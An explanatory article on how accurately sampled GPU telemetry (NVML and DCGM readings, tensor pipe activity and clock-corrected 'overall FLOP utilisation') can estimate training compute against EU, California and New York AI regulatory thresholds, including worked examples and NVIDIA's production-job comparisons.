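# Accuracy of sampled compute metering for AI training thresholds

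## What the thresholds count and what a meter can read

Sampled compute metering estimates how much arithmetic a group of computer chips has done. An operator or inspector reads the state of each chip at intervals (how busy its circuits are, how fast its clock runs, how much power it draws) and adds up the readings over weeks or months, instead of counting every operation. Interest in the method comes mostly from laws in the European Union, California and New York that place duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. Applying these laws requires an estimate of the operations used in training.

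The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers held in the computer's equivalent of scientific notation. A FLOP count is a total, like a distance, while speed is measured in FLOP per second. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that people often confuse the two, even in official documents.

In a training run, a developer sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. The developer repeatedly passes data through the model, measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Most developers do this on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the theoretical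 peak of NVIDIA's H100 as close to 10^15 FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 300 years to perform the 10^25 operations at which the heaviest European duties begin. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that count toward making a model under a given rule. It appeals to legislators largely because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. Erben and colleagues add that capability has tended to rise with compute along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws, and that outsiders such as the company renting out the chips could check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on developers who can afford to meet them.

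The link between compute and capability is the weakest part of this case. Better algorithms keep getting more out of the same number of operations, and developers now obtain some of a model's ability from steps after the main training run or from extra computation while the model is answering. Erben and colleagues give the example of preference tuning for Tülu 405B, in which developers train a finished model on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5×10^20 FLOP, against some 4×10^25 for the original training. They warn that steps that use so little compute can still improve abilities that bear on systemic risk, and they would use thresholds only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. The Commission also concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. A developer close to a threshold still needs to know its compute total, because its legal duties depend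 on that total whatever the model can do.

### The figures in force

The AI Act itself contains one figure, 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this figure is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence.

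The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two further figures. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them.

The lower of the two thresholds is 10^23 FLOP. Above it, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. This test is only indicative, and there are exceptions in both directions. For example, a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records that the consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Even with the higher figure, it is unclear whether many models exceed the threshold. The Stack's *not sure if youve developed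 a general purpose ai model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

Under the remaining EU threshold, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses one third of the relevant fixed threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

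The American figure is ten times the higher European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chips can multiply integers too, so a meter that tracked only floating-point work would miss operations that California counts. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

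The Commission can change the 10^25 figure. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. No revised figure has surfaced since, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 10^23, 10^25 and one third in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July, left the provisions on general-purpose models applying as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal bulletin, gives the scope guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025, so this is probably an error in the year rather than a sign of a new edition.

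Enforcement changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to request technical documentation from model providers, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Which work belongs in the total

An annex to the guidelines sets out how providers should estimate training compute. The term has two meanings there, so the same model can have two correct totals. For the 10^23 threshold, it covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it is cumulative, and the European Commission asks providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

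The difference is clearest with synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. If the data are not publicly accessible, the cumulative total includes the operations used to generate them, even for samples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count because the ten were selected from them. If a developer builds a model by merging the weights (parameters) of earlier models, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

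The Commission also lists work that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), so long as they are purely diagnostic
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older one
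- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during fine-tuning
- recomputing activations to save memory, which the next part explains

Whether compute used to generate synthetic data should count is open to dispute. Erben and colleagues would exclude it entirely under their own test, because a developer can reuse the data for a different model and generating the data does not itself update any parameters. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital but exempted publicly accessible data, reasoning that a provider may be unable to tell which of that text is synthetic.

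The list is hard to apply with a meter because a GPU generating private training data does much the same arithmetic as one running a safety evaluation. Only records kept outside the chip can separate the two. A later section covers sorting measured work into runs.

### The two formulas

The Commission describes two ways to reach a total. The architecture-based approach starts from the mathematics of the model. For some large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, it reduces to

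C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about four more.

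The annex applies this to several unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is about 7.5×10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 line. Model C has only 600 million parameters, but its 36 trillion training tokens bring its compute to 1.3×10^23 FLOP, above the line.

The shortcut leaves out the operations that compare the tokens of a passage with one another, which grow with the length of the passage. A footnote in the annex treats the omission as negligible when a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of its input length in tokens. Read literally, that test is met by practically every modern language model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which the footnote cites, instead requires the model's width to be far larger than a twelfth of the input length. Width is the length of the list of numbers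 representing each token, and it is far smaller than the parameter count. By that paper's accounting, if a model with a width of 8,192 trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, the omitted operations come to about 8% of those counted. With passages of 131,072 tokens, they exceed those counted. A provider who trains mostly on long passages should count all the operations instead of using the shortcut.

The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

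C = N · L · H · U

- N is the number of GPUs or other hardware units.
- L is the duration of use in seconds.
- H is the peak theoretical performance of one unit in FLOP per second.
- U is the average utilisation over that time, as a share of the peak.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider splits the run into periods, applies the formula to each and adds up the results.

Model B in the annex, an image generator, shows where the uncertainty sits. Its developer's published description gives 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, so N · L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2×10^8 GPU-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 TFLOP per second, which is 3×10^14 FLOP per second. Had the chips run at their peak throughout, the total would have been

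7.2×10^8 × 3×10^14 = 2.16×10^23 FLOP.

They did not, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%. That gives 1.08×10^23 FLOP, which the annex rounds to the threshold of 10^23. The unrounded figure is 8% above the threshold, and a utilisation of just over 46% would result in exactly 10^23. Erben and colleagues report 20% to 60% as the usual range in language-model training. Across that range, the same 200,000 hours yield between 4.3×10^22 and 1.3×10^23 FLOP.

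The other three terms are comparatively easy to establish. N comes from the cluster's inventory, L from the job scheduler's log and H from the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is harder because it depends on the software, on how fast data reach the arithmetic units and on how long chips wait for each other, and it varies from one moment to the next. It therefore has to be measured while the chips work, using telemetry, which consists of readings of a chip's state collected during operation.

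When a cluster mixes types of chip, the annex's formula requires providers to average H over the types, weighted by the number of units, and multiply by an average U. This is right only if all types have the same utilisation. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 older chips with a peak of 300 TFLOP per second each, running at 60% utilisation, and 1,000 newer ones with a peak of 1,000, running at 30%. Together they perform 480,000 TFLOP per second, but the averages (650 and 45%) give 585,000, which is 22% too high. A provider with separate readings for each type can avoid the error by computing a total for each and adding them.

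### Model operations and hardware operations

The annex refers to "GPU utilisation" without specifying what it is a percentage of, and two readings of the term give different totals.

Developers commonly report model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. This compares the speed at which a run gets through tokens with the speed that the hardware would allow at its peak. For a dense language model it is

MFU = (6 · P · tokens per second) / (N · H).

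Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels N and H, leaving 6 · P · tokens per second · L. Since L is in seconds, tokens per second · L is the number of tokens, D, and the result is 6PD again. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two approaches as one possible way to verify a declared total. This check is useful only when U is measured on the chips. If the provider took U from MFU, agreement proves very little because the second calculation just rearranges the first.

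Chip readings, however, reflect hardware operations, meaning everything the chips executed. MFU and 6PD concern model operations, the ones the model's mathematics requires. The two totals differ because chips also do work that the mathematics does not require. For example, developers pad short passages with blank tokens so that all passages in a batch have equal length, and the chips multiply the blanks along with the real tokens.

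Recomputed activations make a bigger difference. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. A run that does this throughout performs a second forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter and token from the required six to eight. A flawless meter of hardware operations would then read a third higher than 6PD, for example 1.07×10^25 for a model with 8×10^24 model operations. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, so the figure a provider may lawfully report is closer to model operations, and anyone starting from telemetry has to subtract the recomputed operations.

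Number formats also complicate the conversion. Under the annex, all operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Erben and colleagues offer some support for this, since at an equal number of operations a model trained in a 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. But the peak H differs between formats, and halving the number of bits typically doubles it. The annex's Model H took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. With a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.6×10^23 FLOP (the annex prints 6.5). Had the developer trained in an 8-bit format for the same hours at the same utilisation, the total would have been roughly 1.3×10^24. To calculate the total from readings of how busy a chip is, the meter's operator therefore also needs to know the format, and which format each phase used if it changed during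 the run.

### What providers report today

No regulator in the EU currently meters any of this. Providers estimate their own totals, and the European Commission lets them use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin is wide partly because a provider should make the first estimate before the main training run begins, when the number of chips and the schedule are still plans. If the planned total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If it does not, the provider should keep tracking its actual use during and after training. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider estimated it.

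The 30% margin applies to the reported figure. In the recomputation case, a provider who reports eight units when the strict total is six is off by two, which is 25% of eight. That is within the margin but uses up most of it, before counting any error in the readings themselves.

It is less clear whether the Commission could check such a report. When the guidelines were still in draft, Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, criticised their reliance on FLOP and said it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit the computation. The published text mostly leaves that open. In Erben and colleagues' view, verifying a hardware-based figure would require utilisation logs for the whole of training, together with MFU figures and the chips' peak performance in the format used. How useful such logs are depends a good deal on the kind of reading they contain.

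### Three kinds of reading

Suppose an employer wants to know how far a delivery van travelled in a day but can only find out by phoning the driver every ten minutes.

The driver might read out the speedometer, which gives a point sample, a value at one instant. The employer multiplies each speed by ten minutes and adds up the results to estimate the distance. This works well on a motorway but badly in a town, where the van may be at a red light during one call and on a fast road during the next. Nothing the van does between calls affects the estimate.

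Or the dashboard might show the mean speed over the past minute, which is a window average. A brief stop no longer spoils the reading, but each call covers only one minute and misses the other nine. If the display averaged over the full ten minutes, the windows would leave no gaps and the total would be right. Accuracy therefore depends on the length of the window relative to the sampling interval, which is the time between successive readings.

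The driver could also read out the odometer, a cumulative counter whose running total only rises. The employer then needs two calls, one in the morning and one in the evening, and the difference between the readings is the distance driven in between, however unevenly the van moved. More calls would show when the van covered that distance but wouldn't change the total.

A GPU's rate of work, in FLOP per second, is like a car's speed, and its total number of operations is like the distance travelled. If r(t) is the rate at time t, the total over a run is the area under the curve of r. Point samples taken at an interval Δ estimate that area as the sum of r(t) · Δ over the readings. Window averages replace each r(t) in the sum with the mean rate over a stretch of time. A counter gives the total directly, as its last value minus its first.

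The usual GPU telemetry readings show how much of the time a circuit was active, how fast the clock was running and how much power the chip drew. Each must be converted into a number of operations. Similarly, an odometer counts wheel turns and converts them to distance using an assumed tyre size, so a van on the wrong tyres will show the wrong mileage however often anyone reads it.

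## Turning GPU activity readings into a count of operations

The hardware formula C = N · L · H · U needs a measured utilisation U. The "GPU utilisation" figure shown by monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi is a poor guide to the number of operations. It comes from NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library), the interface through which software queries the state of a chip. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines it as the percentage of the past sample period during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product.

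GPU utilisation does not depend on how much of the chip a kernel occupies. An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which execute instructions in parallel. Utilisation is 100% if a kernel keeps one SM busy and leaves the other 131 idle, and also if it occupies all 132 but spends most of its time waiting for data. Two chips that both show 100% for a month can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in the number of operations they perform.

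### Tensor pipe activity

DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), NVIDIA's monitoring software for large installations, offers readings that track arithmetic more closely. They come from hardware counters, which are circuits that count events inside the chip. The *Profiling* section of NVIDIA's DCGM manual defines SM activity as the share of time in which an SM had at least one warp active, averaged over all SMs. A warp is a group of 32 threads that execute together. By this measure, the kernel on a single SM would register as less than 1%. However, a warp still counts as active while it waits for memory. NVIDIA considers a value of 0.8 or more necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

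Tensor pipe activity is more useful here. It is the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are working. Training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which runs by far the fastest on Tensor Cores. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that in one cycle, an SM on an H100 can perform 4,096 16-bit operations on its Tensor Cores and 256 32-bit operations on its general-purpose units. They cite an earlier finding that matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A count based on the Tensor Cores alone would miss the other 0.2%, which is too little to matter for a threshold.

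A tensor pipe activity of 0.2 can mean, for example, that a fifth of the SMs worked at full rate the whole time, or that all of them worked at full rate for a fifth of the time. The chip performs the same number of operations either way, so the difference matters to an engineer looking for a bottleneck but doesn't affect the count.

NVIDIA defines the tensor pipe to include both integer and floating-point matrix instructions. This suits California's rule, which counts both, but could inflate a total under the EU rule, which counts only floating-point operations. On recent chips, NVML can separate the two types. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists one reading for all tensor instructions and others for particular types, including integer (IMMA), half-precision (HMMA) and double-precision (DMMA).

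DCGM provides these readings once a second by default and at most once every 100 milliseconds, and the monitoring software needs administrator rights on the machine. Some chips cannot count every quantity at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of counters and estimates each quantity from the time its counter was on. If an operator then requests readings too often, some come back as zeros, which look the same as readings from an idle chip.

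Gaps also appear when developers use a more detailed profiling tool that needs the same counters. NVIDIA advises them to pause DCGM's collection first, and DCGM then returns blanks for every GPU that the same monitoring process covers until collection resumes. A meter that treated these blanks as zeros would miss any operations the GPUs performed during the pause, which could be many if the developers were profiling the training run itself.

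### Correcting for the clock

Tensor pipe activity is a share of clock cycles, but the number of cycles per second varies because a GPU continually adjusts its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. In a DCGM manual example, a test program on an A100 reaches 93% tensor pipe activity but only 253 TFLOP per second, which is 84% of the 300 that the European Commission assumes as that chip's peak. A clock below its maximum would explain most of the difference between 93% and 84%.

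The effect can be much larger on a chip that sits idle part of the time. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports periods when SM activity was higher than GPU utilisation on H100s at RWTH Aachen University. This can happen, even though an SM can only be active while a kernel is running, because GPU utilisation is a share of time and SM activity is a share of cycles.

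Suppose a chip works for 30 seconds at 1,800 MHz and then idles for 30 seconds at 345 MHz. It is busy for half of the minute but for 84% of the clock cycles, because the busy half contains 54 billion cycles and the idle half only about 10 billion. The two shares would match if the clock were locked at a fixed frequency. Locking it in normal operation uses more energy or slows the chip, so Wassermann and colleagues corrected the readings for the clock instead. In tests with a range of scientific programs and benchmarks, this cut the average difference between SM activity and the result of NVIDIA's detailed profiler from 28 percentage points to 2.3. Tensor readings seemed to depend on the clock in the same way.

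Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, build the correction into a measure they call overall FLOP utilisation, or OFU. They wanted it for efficiency, not regulation: when they reviewed a group of the company's clusters, only about a fifth of the workloads reported any MFU. OFU needs no cooperation from the training software. Its derivation takes a few lines. Let

- A be the tensor pipe activity,
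- f the clock frequency in cycles per second,
- f_max the highest frequency at which the Tensor Cores run, and
- k the number of operations that a chip's Tensor Cores perform in one fully active cycle.

A chip that is active in a share A of its cycles performs about A · k operations per cycle on average. There are f cycles in a second, so its actual speed is

A · k · f operations per second.

The chip's theoretical peak is the speed it would reach if every cycle were active and the clock ran at its maximum:

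H = k · f_max.

OFU is the first speed divided by the second:

OFU = (A · k · f) / (k · f_max) = A · f / f_max.

OFU is convenient because k, which depends on the number format, cancels, so the formula works without anybody knowing which format the developer chose.

If f is the mean clock over the same window as A, the correction is exact. In the example above, the mean clock is 1,072.5 MHz, and 84% of that is an average of 900 million active cycles per second. That matches a chip that spent half of the minute at 1,800 MHz. However, DCGM reports activity as a window average and the clock as a point sample. The next section examines the error this causes.

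### From OFU to operations

OFU can take the place of U in the Commission's hardware formula:

C = N · L · H · OFU.

Take 1,024 H100s that work for 30 days with an average tensor pipe activity of 0.40 and a clock of 1,650 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830. OFU is 0.40 × 1,650 / 1,830, or 0.361. The chip's 16-bit peak is 989.4 TFLOP per second, so each chip averages about 357 TFLOP per second. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, which makes 2.65×10^9 GPU-seconds for the whole cluster. The total is

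2.65×10^9 × 3.57×10^14 ≈ 9.5×10^23 FLOP.

If "GPU utilisation" read 100% throughout, using it in the formula instead would give 2.6×10^24 operations, almost three times as many. Using tensor pipe activity without accounting for clock speed would make the count about 11% too high.

### Number formats

The calculation above assumes that all the work was in 16-bit formats. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle in FP8, an 8-bit format. If half of the active cycles had run in FP8, the readings and OFU would be the same, but the average k would be 1.5 times its 16-bit value and the total would be 1.4×10^24 FLOP. If all the active cycles had run in FP8, the total would be 1.9×10^24 FLOP.

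OFU still measures utilisation correctly in all three cases, since the Tensor Cores were equally busy. The error arises when a meter's operator converts OFU back into operations, because the peak H used in that conversion includes the k that cancelled earlier. On ten times as many chips, the 16-bit and half-FP8 calculations give 9.5×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 operations, on opposite sides of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

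The possible error grows with newer chips. NVIDIA's GB200 also supports NVFP4, a 4-bit format with a theoretical peak four times that of the 16-bit formats and eight times that of TF32, a shortened version of the ordinary 32-bit format. Pedersen and colleagues checked whether OFU, multiplied by the right peak, reproduces such differences. For large matrices on a GB200, the measured speed relative to TF32 was 1.78 times in 16-bit, 3.27 times in FP8 and 6.10 times in NVFP4. The speeds they calculated from OFU were 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75 times, which are too high by 4%, 7% and 11%. The excess rises as the format gets shorter. They regard these results as agreement, and for monitoring efficiency that is probably right.

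In one production run, NVIDIA trained a language model on 6,144 GB200s with a mixture of 16-bit, FP8 and NVFP4 arithmetic, and the engineers switched to 16-bit alone several times for debugging. The number of operations per second stayed roughly constant through the switches, but OFU rose because the Tensor Cores needed more active cycles for the same number of operations. A meter that multiplied OFU by one constant peak would have recorded a false jump in compute each time the run switched to 16-bit.

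For a mixed run, Pedersen and colleagues replace H with an effective peak:

P_eff = (F_1 + F_2 + …) / (F_1/P_1 + F_2/P_2 + …)

where F_i is the number of operations in format i and P_i the chip's peak in that format. In the half-FP8 example, the 8-bit cycles produce two thirds of the operations. With the 16-bit peak rounded to 989 and the 8-bit peak to 1,978, the formula gives 1,484 TFLOP per second, one and a half times the 16-bit peak, as it should. An ordinary average with the same weights would give 1,648, which is 11% too high.

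The formula requires the number of operations in each format, but operations are what a meter is supposed to count. NVIDIA's engineers got these numbers from the training software. A meter without that source would need to know the share of active cycles in each format. The ordinary average of the peaks, weighted by cycles, would then be correct.

NVML's separate readings for different types of tensor instruction could supply part of this, but the type of instruction does not always match the format the developer asked for. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library picks the fastest route for each multiplication, and Pedersen and colleagues found that it may send TF32 work to kernels that rely heavily on the 16-bit circuits. A meter's operator would need to test which readings respond to which format on each type of chip, especially for FP8 and NVFP4.

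### The peak rate

The peak H is easy to look up, but it has to match the clock in the OFU formula. Pedersen and colleagues reconstruct NVIDIA's published figure for the H100 from its parts:

132 SMs × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1,830 million cycles per second = 989.4 TFLOP per second.

The 1,830 MHz limit applies to Tensor Cores working in the shorter formats. The rest of the SM can run at up to 1,980 MHz. An operator is likely to come across the higher number, since NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of DCGM readings, includes a field for the maximum SM clock. Using it as f_max with the published peak makes every total 7.6% too low. In the example, 9.5×10^23 would become 8.8×10^23.

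The error disappears if the operator calculates the peak from the same maximum clock as the OFU, because f_max then cancels and the total depends only on activity, actual clock and k. But calculating the peak at 1,980 MHz and the OFU at 1,830 MHz would make the total 8% too high.

A smaller uncertainty arises in the opposite case, when the SM clock reads more than 1,830 MHz. OFU as Pedersen and colleagues compute it would then use a clock speed above the Tensor Cores' limit and overstate the operations by up to 8%. Heavy matrix work can hold the clock well below that level, so this probably matters most for lightly loaded chips. Pedersen and colleagues know of no public document that gives a separate Tensor Core clock for the GB200. Calculating the chip's peak from the SM's maximum clock of 2,062 MHz gives almost exactly the published 2,500 TFLOP per second.

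### Tile padding

Even with the right format and peak, a total from OFU tends to exceed the number of operations that the model's mathematics requires. One reason is padding in matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations, since each of the M · N results is a sum of K products. The GPU divides the result into rectangular tiles and computes them separately. If the matrix does not fill a whole number of tiles, the software pads the last ones with zeros, and the Tensor Cores multiply those zeros too, which brings the total above 2MNK.

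Suppose the tiles measure 256 by 160 and the result is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Exactly 16 tiles fit from top to bottom. Covering the width takes 25.6 tiles, which the software has to round up to 26, so the chip computes 4,160 columns and does 1.6% more work than necessary. With 300 rows and columns, the same tiles would cover 512 by 320, and the extra work would be 82%. Some kernels also group tiles into clusters and round up again to complete the last cluster. If the clusters are pairs, a matrix 17 tiles high takes up 18, which adds another 5.9%.

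Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on H100s and GB200s. Its size depends mainly on the size of the matrices:

- For square matrices of at least 4,096 rows, with dimensions in multiples of 128, the mean was 2–3% and the maximum about 9%.
- For matrices of similar size with arbitrary dimensions, the mean was around 5% and the maximum about 12%.
- Below 512 rows, which developers rarely use for large models, the overhead could exceed 50%.

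Overhead also depends on the number format, because NVIDIA's library uses different kernels for different formats. TF32 had more overhead than the others, up to 33% for small matrices.

Padding can only add operations, so it biases every total upwards, and taking more readings does not reduce the bias. The bias can be corrected if the matrix shapes and the choice of kernel are known. For NVIDIA's newest family of kernels, each kernel's name contains the tile sizes, and predictions from the name came within 1,000 operations of the measured count in every test. A profiler records these names, but DCGM's ordinary readings do not include them.

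### Tests on single multiplications

To test OFU's accuracy under controlled conditions, Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of random dimensions, 500 for each combination of chip and format, repeating each for five minutes. They could calculate the required operations exactly, so they knew the true utilisation. They compared the true utilisation with OFU and with an adjusted OFU, using a profiler's operation count to remove the padding from the latter.

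| Chip and format | Mean error of OFU (points) | Mean error after adjustment (points) | Adjusted results within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

On the H100, adjusting for padding left hardly any error, which is strong evidence for the derivation that activity and clock together measure the operations. On the GB200, the adjustment made little difference on average and made the FP8 result slightly worse. The adjusted figures there were about one point too low, which the paper attributes to sampling overhead. Before the adjustment, padding had partly offset this error by raising the figures.

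These errors are in percentage points of utilisation, so their effect on the total depends on how busy the chips are. An error of 1.9 points is about 4% of the total at 50% utilisation, but almost 10% at 20%. The readings came from a profiler that sampled the chips 10,000 times a second, a thousand times as often as DCGM can, while each chip ran a single steady task. The table therefore shows the formula's accuracy under nearly ideal conditions.

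### The 608 production jobs

A more realistic test used the 608 training jobs that one of NVIDIA's research groups ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and occupied between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. Pedersen and colleagues calculated OFU from DCGM readings taken every 30 seconds. They compared it with the MFU that Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, calculated for each job from the model's architecture and the time the job took.

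OFU and MFU had almost identical averages, 25.0% and 25.1%, but they often differed widely for individual jobs. The mean absolute difference was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilisation, and in 6.7% of jobs the difference was more than 20 points. The correlation coefficient r was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

Much of the disagreement came from 82 jobs for which Megatron-LM had miscounted the operations. Excluding them raises r to 0.78, the figure in the paper's abstract. For a compute meter, the size of the differences is more useful than r, which would be 1 even if OFU were always twice MFU. In 16.7% of the remaining jobs, the two still differed by more than 10 percentage points. With utilisation averaging around 25%, a gap of that size could change a job's operation count by 40%.

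The results look better for large jobs, which could bring a model near a threshold. The mean absolute difference was below 5 points in every group with 768 GPUs or more, and ranged from about 2% (1,536 GPUs) to 12% (1,024 GPUs) of the group's mean MFU. The difference was much larger for jobs on 16 GPUs, at 12.2 points on a mean MFU of 23.8%. However, two of the large groups contain only nine or ten jobs, and the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs had nearly identical MFU, so they may amount to very few independent tests.

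Absolute differences also leave out the sign of the error, which matters for a threshold total. When an operator adds up jobs, the errors largely cancel if OFU is a little high in some and a little low in others, but they accumulate if it is high in all of them. Padding and recomputation both push OFU above MFU, which suggests that OFU tends to be too high for correctly counted jobs.

The 711-hour run on 6,144 GB200s shows the best agreement so far. OFU and MFU differed by less than one point on average once the engineers used the effective peak for the mixed formats. The correlation was 0.72 from moment to moment and 0.98 when they averaged over each of the run's 174 jobs. Both large data sets come from NVIDIA's own research groups and software, so they cover a narrower range of practices than a regulator would encounter.

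### Miscounted operations in Megatron-LM

Megatron-LM's figures for the 82 miscounted jobs were counts of model operations, and some were wrong by a factor of three. The Commission's architecture-based approach also relies on such counts.

The most striking case was a group of jobs on 288 GPUs. A typical one trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Megatron-LM reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the company, but its OFU was 25.58%.

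The model's designers had added a step that compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before it reached the experts. The experts' matrices were therefore a quarter of the width that Megatron-LM's formula used, and needed a quarter of the operations. The compression did not affect the other parts of the model, so the formula overstated the total number of operations by a factor of about three instead of four. With the correct formula, MFU fell to 18.45%.

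The corrected MFU is still 7.13 percentage points below OFU. Pedersen and colleagues divide this gap by OFU and get 28%, the share of operations registered by the counters that the corrected formula leaves out. Dividing by the corrected MFU instead gives 39%, the amount by which a total based on OFU would overstate the model operations.

The choice matters under the EU rule because the Commission's 30% margin is a share of the reported estimate. If the corrected MFU is right and there are no other errors, a provider that reported the OFU total for this job would be off by 28% of its reported figure, just inside the margin. A provider that reported the original software count would be off by 66% of its figure, well outside the margin.

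The paper concludes that large gaps between the two measures consistently came from software errors, not from OFU. This convincingly explains the drop in the gap from 54% to 18%, but not the remaining 18%. Padding may contribute, since experts tend to work with small matrices, and so may recomputation, but a mean padding overhead of 2–5% would be far too small to explain the rest on its own.

A similar miscount affected jobs that trained a hybrid model with 8 billion parameters. The model had several kinds of layers, including Mamba layers, which process text in sequence instead of comparing every token with the others. The version of Megatron-LM in use counted every layer as standard attention plus a dense network, and reported an MFU of 24.51% when the OFU was 15.56%. NVIDIA's engineers then changed the formula to count each kind of layer separately. In later runs of a similar model, the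 MFU was 17.8–18.0% and the OFU was 18.5–18.7%, a relative difference of only 3–4%.

Both mistakes made the reported compute too high, but a formula that left out a new component would make it too low. A total from OFU provides a check in either case because it does not depend on a correct description of the architecture. A gap of 5% or 10% between the OFU total and the formula's total could easily come from padding. If they differ by a factor of two, someone should check the formula and the number format used for the peak before the provider reports either total.

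### Recomputed activations

Recomputation causes a gap between MFU and OFU even when both figures are correct. Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model that NVIDIA trained on 256 GB200s. The software reported an MFU of 26%, while OFU was 34%. The developers had used recomputation throughout, but the software's formula did not include the second forward pass this requires. When the engineers added it, the reported MFU rose to 33%, within a percentage point of OFU.

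The corrected figure of 33% measures how hard the chips are working. The original 26% is a better starting point for the EU threshold, because the Commission lets providers leave recomputation out. A total based on OFU would be about 31% higher than one based on the 26% figure.

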